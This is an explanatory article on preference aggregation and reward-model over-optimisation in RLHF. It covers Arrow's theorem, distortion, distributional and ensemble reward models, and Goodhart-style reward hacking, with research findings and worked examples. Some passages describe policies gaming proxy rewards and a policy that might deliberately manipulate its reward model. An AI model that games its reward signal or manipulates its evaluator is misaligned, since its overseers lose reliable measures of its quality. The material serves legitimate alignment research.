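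The outcome also depends on C, which nobody in the majority wants. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding ten paraphrases of C would push B's average win rate close to 100% and leave A's at 60%. This could easily happen, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that scores may partly reflect how many variants of an answer the model sampled. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2025 remedy that reweights the Bradley-Terry loss to make it robust to such copies.

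### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Switching to a better voting rule can't remove every fault of this kind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
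- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Pooled reward model training breaks the third condition, as the effect of C shows. The theorem guarantees a failure only for some sets of rankings, so it doesn't mean that a reward model must fail on every prompt or that all rules are equally bad. For example, majority preferences never form a cycle if people differ only in their ideal answer length and like an answer less the further it is from that length. The theorem also covers only rules that turn individual rankings into one group ranking, so it doesn't apply if developers measure how strongly people feel or train several models for different people.

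*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on this field, called social choice theory, when deciding who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues tested RLHF against two standard conditions, Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's second condition, and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the final ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever some available ranking does so.

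Ge and colleagues study reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that Bradley-Terry training of these models can violate both conditions, and can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A. This happens because the model has a limited set of weights, so changing one to fix the ranking of one pair also changes the scores of other pairs. Ranking the unanimous pair wrongly can therefore give a lower loss overall. Real reward models also end in a weighted sum, but training changes their features too, so the result strictly applies only when developers freeze the rest of the network. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley-Terry training does, but leaves non-linear reward models to future work.

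### Adding up utilities instead of votes

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found a way around Arrow's result by starting from utilities instead of rankings. He assumed that each person's choices between gambles meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the group's choices do too, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

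$$U(y) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(y).$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so someone has to judge how one person's gain compares with another's. In the 51–49 example, B wins if the benefits of 1 and 10 are on a common scale and everyone has equal weight. But a developer could reasonably decide that everyone should have equal influence, and rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. With only two responses, each person then gains 1 from getting the response they prefer, so A wins.

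Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited pooled comparisons aren't always enough to determine which response has the higher average utility. They also show that Bradley-Terry scores do rank responses by average utility when people's utilities vary randomly around the average in the same way for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because a minority has an unusually large stake in one response.

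Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that users waver, so that a user chooses $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(y) - u(z)])$. At $\kappa = 5$, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, for the worst possible population. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

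$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 2.53 at $\kappa = 5$. To see why, suppose 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly. The few who care a great deal can't choose A more than 100% of the time, and the slight leanings of everyone else cancel them out. A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other response, but nothing in the data shows it.

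RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum. Without a KL limit, it is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, which is twice the minimum. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. In the example that shows this, labelers mostly compare A and B with a third response that the reference policy almost never writes. The fitted reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order because labelers seldom compare them directly, and the KL limit leaves the policy little choice but those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. That case is closer to InstructGPT, where most comparisons used responses from the supervised models.

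### Training without a scalar

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a model that takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because this model doesn't need to assign each response a number, it can represent cyclic preferences. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

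In the three-annotator cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any other policy, so it is the equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues show that choosing the equilibrium policy achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in their setting, with or without a KL limit.

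The method still counts only how many people prefer each option. In the 51–49 example, A wins 51% of comparisons, so the equilibrium is to always give A, and the minority's strong preference has no effect.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate content by gradually removing noise. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) drops the simultaneous game and instead models refinement as a sequence in which people tend to prefer each new output to the last.

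### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy keeps a score but makes it a distribution. One version of their reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that people prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right).$$

This is Thurstone's 1927 formula with a separate spread for each item. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

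They tested both on Anthropic's 2022 data, which combine judgements of helpfulness and of harm. They trained reward models on the combined data without indicating which of the two each labeler had judged. Then they scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful reply scored higher than the safe one. The cautious versions in the table score a response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the average.

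| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed steps | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed steps, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

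The best cautious model preferred harmful replies about half as often as the standard model, but was two points less accurate. Both versions that predicted a distribution did worse than the standard model until the researchers used the low percentile. The disagreement was between two sets of instructions, not between people with different values, and the experiment scored existing replies without training a policy on the new scores.

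Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach on disagreements between people. Standard reward models scored the two responses in a divisive pair about as far apart as those in a pair people agreed on, even when trained on every individual vote. The researchers' distributional model was better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They add two yes-or-no labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and 1, a response that clears the low one 93% of the time and the high one 69% of the time must have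 a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The method improved both reward models and the policies trained on them, but the extra labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the measured spread partly reflects those models' outputs.

A mean and a spread describe a distribution with a single peak, which fits poorly when half of people love a response and half hate it. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model draws many sample scores for each response and can produce several peaks. It produced more peaks for responses whose repeated human ratings disagreed more.

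### Several reward models, or one for each person

A small set of reward models can represent disagreements that a single model cannot. In the three-annotator cycle, three equally weighted reward models, one for each annotator's ranking, reproduce every two-to-one split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this property pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that favour one response equals the share of people who do.

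Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small approximate one provably always exists. For an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Developers then train one policy for each reward model. They can show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to its weight.

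The method doesn't need a record of who made each choice, so it can't recover the actual groups. If half of people like short answers and half like formal ones, the totals don't show whether the two halves are the same people. The researchers also show how to drop reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. That keeps out extreme views, but it could also exclude a small group whose needs are different, such as the students who depend on the Pell Grant.

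Personalised reward models go further by using information about each user or group. They suit cases like the necklace question, where giving one person a long answer doesn't prevent another from getting a short one. Halpern and colleagues object that small groups provide little data, that people with identical recorded traits can still disagree sharply, and that models of individuals often depend on strong assumptions about how tastes vary. They also warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, which is one reason they prefer a small set of reward models to one per user.

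Lambert and colleagues add that personalisation raises the question of which values a developer should allow a model to adopt. A user's own taste can settle how long an answer should be, but when a request affects others, someone has to answer that question for all users at once. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, annotators disagreed about whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government, and about whether to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, whose treatment could depend on the answer.

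## What happens when the score is optimised too far?

Even if developers collect comparisons from exactly the people whose preferences should count, the reward model only estimates what those people would say about responses they never saw. Training pushes the policy towards responses that the model rates highly. At first the responses get better, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking, and they often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty produced near-gibberish that the sentiment classifier rated almost perfect.

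### A reward model standing in for people

Researchers must measure quality at many points to find where it starts to fall, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulation instead. They treated the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and called it the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are the proxy rewards.

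They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both rewards throughout. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The horizontal axis of their graphs is $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they could calculate it exactly. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

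$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Draws per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

This calculation assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that when responses do tie, the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. In the earlier example with only three possible responses, the best of 4 had a divergence of 0.53 nats, a little below the 0.64 in the table.

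### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ determines how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

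Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R = \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b \log d - b$, which gives

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{a/b - 1}.$$

The same formulas show how far optimisation can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. For best-of-n, this happens at $d = a/b$, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it happens at $e$ times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the peak KL divergence. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n quality peaks at 4 nats, with about 150 draws per prompt, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats.

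The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't hold close to the start, and the team picked it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. By 30,000 draws the best answer was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

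For the same improvement, PPO moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n only selects among responses the starting policy already generates, while each PPO update builds on the last, and some of the resulting change is unrelated to reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

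### Bigger reward models, more data, bigger policies

Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted every size, while $b$ fell as size increased. A larger reward model therefore barely changed the early gains from PPO but delayed the decline.

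More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting more data worked better than repeating it. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher quality than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This was surprising because the stronger policy might have been expected to find the reward model's faults sooner.

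This evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes, and results from a newer study conflict with it for one kind of judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories using online DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of roughly 460, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the smaller ones near the end. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies did better. Whether a stronger policy over-optimises sooner may therefore depend on the judge.

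In all these results, the gold standard is itself a learned model, often from the same family as the proxies, so it may share faults with them that the experiments can't detect. Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they want.

### Why quality stops rising, and why it falls

One cause is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. Among responses with proxy reward $s$, the average gold reward is

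$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, then on average half of any gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. A response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, because selecting for high proxy reward favours errors that inflate the score as much as it favours good answers.

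This makes the proxy overestimate quality, but it can't make quality fall. The fraction in the formula is positive and doesn't depend on $s$, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Since the measured gold rewards did fall, either the errors were distributed very differently or something else was going wrong.

Gao and colleagues attribute overoptimisation mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The reward model learns which features go with quality in that data, but optimisation moves the policy towards responses that are rare there. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model might learn that length is good. Once the policy writes answers longer than those in the data, extra length may no longer improve them, but the score keeps rising.

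Suppose that in the three-response example, A is a poor answer, B is a good one and C is a padded version of B that labelers hardly ever saw. As before, the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, but their true values are 0, 2 and 1.

| Draws | Chance of returning B | Chance of returning C | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
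|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.14 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.63 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The first few draws mostly replace A with B, which is a real improvement. Later draws mostly replace B with C. The reward model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and those two account for all of the early gain.

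Gao and colleagues discuss two other mechanisms. In the first, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In their experiment, this would look much like selection on noise. In the second, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

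### A small average error can do large damage

Reward model training minimises the average error over the comparisons in the data, but optimisation favours responses that the model overrates, even if they are rare. Suppose the reference policy writes a particular worthless response once in 100,000 draws. The reward model overrates it by 15 points and scores all other responses equally and correctly. Its average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.00015 points, and a validation set of a few thousand comparisons would probably miss the fault. But at a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies that response's weight by $e^{15}$, or 3.3 million, and writes it 97% of the time. Best-of-16 would return it for only about one prompt in 6,000. PPO would also have to sample the response before it could learn to repeat it, so real training may never reach the theoretical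 optimum.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example where all but one of the comparisons are between the same two options, and the remaining one involves a third. The probability that this one comparison is misleading doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the expected loss of a policy that maximises the fitted reward stays above 0.1.

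Real reward models show the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, accuracy at the largest model size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as RLHF went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The preference data determined how the models scored ordinary responses, but their scores for other responses depended on the random seeds.

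### What a KL penalty can do

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy producing responses that the reward model can score reliably. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it did so only by stopping the policy earlier. They trained policies with several penalty strengths and found that, at a given distance from the starting policy, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. They add that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

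A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also limit how much the policy improves. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and the policy was markedly worse than it could have been. Raychev and colleagues found that weaker regularisation generally gave better stories over the range they tried. The smallest of their five coefficients, 0.002, did best, and the largest, 0.1, did worst. Those runs presumably stopped before the peak, when a penalty was still only holding back improvement.

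Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out exactly what the optimal policy gains. For any prompt, the rise in average score is

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big].$$

In the three-response example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.70 and 0.58, and the average score rises by their sum, 1.28, from 0.70 to 1.98. When scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the rise equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which explains why gains often grow with the square root of the divergence.

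They also prove that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and with $1/\beta$. The optimal policy's formula shows why. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the policy gives it $e^{1/\beta}$ times too much weight relative to the others. This factor is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The penalty can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability shrinks more slowly. For example, a policy might behave like the reference policy except that, with probability $10/t$, it writes a response overrated by at least $t$ points. This raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points or more. If the reference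 policy's chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.08 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00015 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. A policy can therefore earn a very high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and no more useful. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, the divergence stays near 10 nats however large $t$ is, so the penalty still discourages this behaviour.

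They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit. This extends the point about normal noise to a much wider class of errors. Independent errors with heavy tails can wipe out the gain, but they don't push quality below its starting level.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models. Most distributions looked close to normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that Starling 7B, a chat reward model, scored about 1.9 points above the average response. The sequence was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. So the catastrophic case seems unlikely for these two models. But independence is doubtful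 in practice, since errors tend to correlate with features such as length. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

### How far can the data take a policy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they argue, the achievable gain grows like

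$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Their model is deliberately simple. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is a sensible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The proof that no method can do better has two parts.

The first half concerns the budget. A standard inequality says that for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Take $Q$ to be the reference policy, which chooses without knowing the rewards, and let $f$ be $t$ times the reward's excess over its mean. The last term is then at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and dividing by $t$ gives

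$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$. The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the $2pM$, and the best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ on average. With a small correction, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log(1 + 2pM)}$.

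Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to the limit by using all $M$ comparisons to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full order. The gain is then within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit when the data and the budget are both large, because $\log \sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$. The result also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

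When data is the limit, the formula implies that more labels increase the gain only slowly. Doubling the gain means making $\log M$ four times as large, so $M$ has to rise to its fourth power. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula also suggests raising the KL budget only as fast as $\log M$, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could raise it by 2.3 nats.

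In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. The same form explained 98.9% and 97.2% for the two larger proxies.

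These figures firmly rule out the faster-growing curves but support the square root less firmly. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Over the range of the experiment, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies, trained on clean labels. The fitted curves also have a free constant $a$, so the fourth-power rule describes the theory better than it describes the fits. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and trained no policy.

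The theory also predicts a ceiling rather than a fall. Optimising beyond that ceiling brings no benefit but does no harm, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate from the data and gives unseen responses an average score. Real reward models extrapolate, and sometimes give unseen responses very high scores.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but it over-optimises in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with other functions of the same log-ratio gap. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written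 ones.

For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, though IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. The formula $d(a - b \log d)$ fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once. With weak regularisation, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, so their decline began before they had seen any comparison twice.

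The cause is that the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose the reference policy writes responses 1 and 2 equally often, and two labelers who compared them disagreed. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy could give each 50%, or it could give each 1% and put the remaining 98% on a third response that nobody has compared. A real dataset covers a tiny share of the possible responses, so there are always many such solutions. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in an artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

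### Stopping in time

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. In a simulation the gold reward shows where the peak is, but in practice developers need a substitute. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and measured its progress with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy changed. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this check is too lenient if both reward models start from the same pretrained network. In their experiments, such reward models gave inflated scores to the responses that the others scored highest.

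Saving and testing intermediate versions of a policy also helps. In the eight settings Raychev and colleagues compared, policies lost an average of 130 Elo points between their best and last versions when the judge reasoned before answering, and 60 when it answered directly.

### Ensembles and pessimism

When reward models disagree about unfamiliar responses, developers can use the disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

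Suppose five reward models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because of a single high score that may be a mistake. Ranking by the lowest score instead puts the second response ahead, 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts the second ahead, because the first response's variance is 4, which reduces its score to 1, while the second's is zero.

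With a quarter of the labels flipped, all three kinds of ensemble improved best-of-n results by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Optimising the mean score still led to over-optimisation, but optimising either of the two cautious scores didn't, even with 12,500 draws. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when the team added a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed. This penalty did not noticeably reduce quality.

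Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are versions of one formula. If the reward $r$ is uncertain, the pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the mean for a very large $\beta$ and the lowest score for a very small one. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 give 2.22. The variance rule gives 1, which is too low here because the rule lowers the result as much for one surprisingly high score as for one surprisingly low score.

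The arbitrary constant also becomes a problem again when scores are combined, because the lowest of five scores means little if the five scales have different zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results were less encouraging than Coste and colleagues'. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles from different pretraining runs beat those that differed only in fine-tuning, but some faults survived because all the members shared them. On one conversation prompt, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Different labels may be one reason for the weaker results. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model and flipped some at random, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, whose biases every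 member can learn. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theory supports this explanation. If the members' errors average out to zero, a large enough ensemble does as well as the gold reward, but adding members doesn't remove shared errors.

Other methods estimate more directly how unfamiliar a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features, then lowering the scores of responses whose features it predicts poorly. This resisted over-optimisation better than the alternatives it was tested against. Pessimism also fixes the problem in the example with a single misleading comparison. If the policy discounts options that the data barely cover, its expected loss shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate.

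### Retraining on fresh comparisons

Pessimism keeps a policy away from unfamiliar responses, some of which may be excellent. Developers can instead ask people about them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of splitting training into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by

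$$b\,d \log k.$$

Two rounds add $0.69\,bd$, a third adds $0.41\,bd$ and a fourth adds $0.29\,bd$. The early slope $a$ doesn't change, so retraining delays the decline but doesn't reduce selection on noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, though for most methods the improvement levelled off after three. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, though some over-optimisation remained.

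Two choices mattered most. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round worked better than continuing from the last policy, because a policy that had already over-optimised seldom recovered, even with a better reward model. Restarting throws away earlier progress. It also breaks the formula's assumption that distances add up, so the levelling off is consistent with Gao and colleagues' prediction but doesn't really test it. The labels in these rounds came from a model whose preferences stay the same however many responses it labels. With people, each round requires new labelling, and in later rounds they have to judge responses that training has already selected for looking good.

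## How can one tell whether a reward model is good?

Over-optimisation shows up only during training, and a training run costs far more than scoring a few thousand responses, so developers would rather pick a good reward model before they start. They usually test a reward model's accuracy by setting aside some labelled comparisons and counting how often it gives the preferred response the higher score.

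Accuracy is easy to compute but hard to interpret. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra) reports that reward models often reach at most 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out human comparisons. Labelers disagree with one another, which limits the achievable accuracy by an unknown amount. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test set, because it is easier to tell a good answer from gibberish than a sound proof from one with a subtle mistake. Finally, accuracy gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how much an error on that pair would matter.

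### Trained for one goal, used for another

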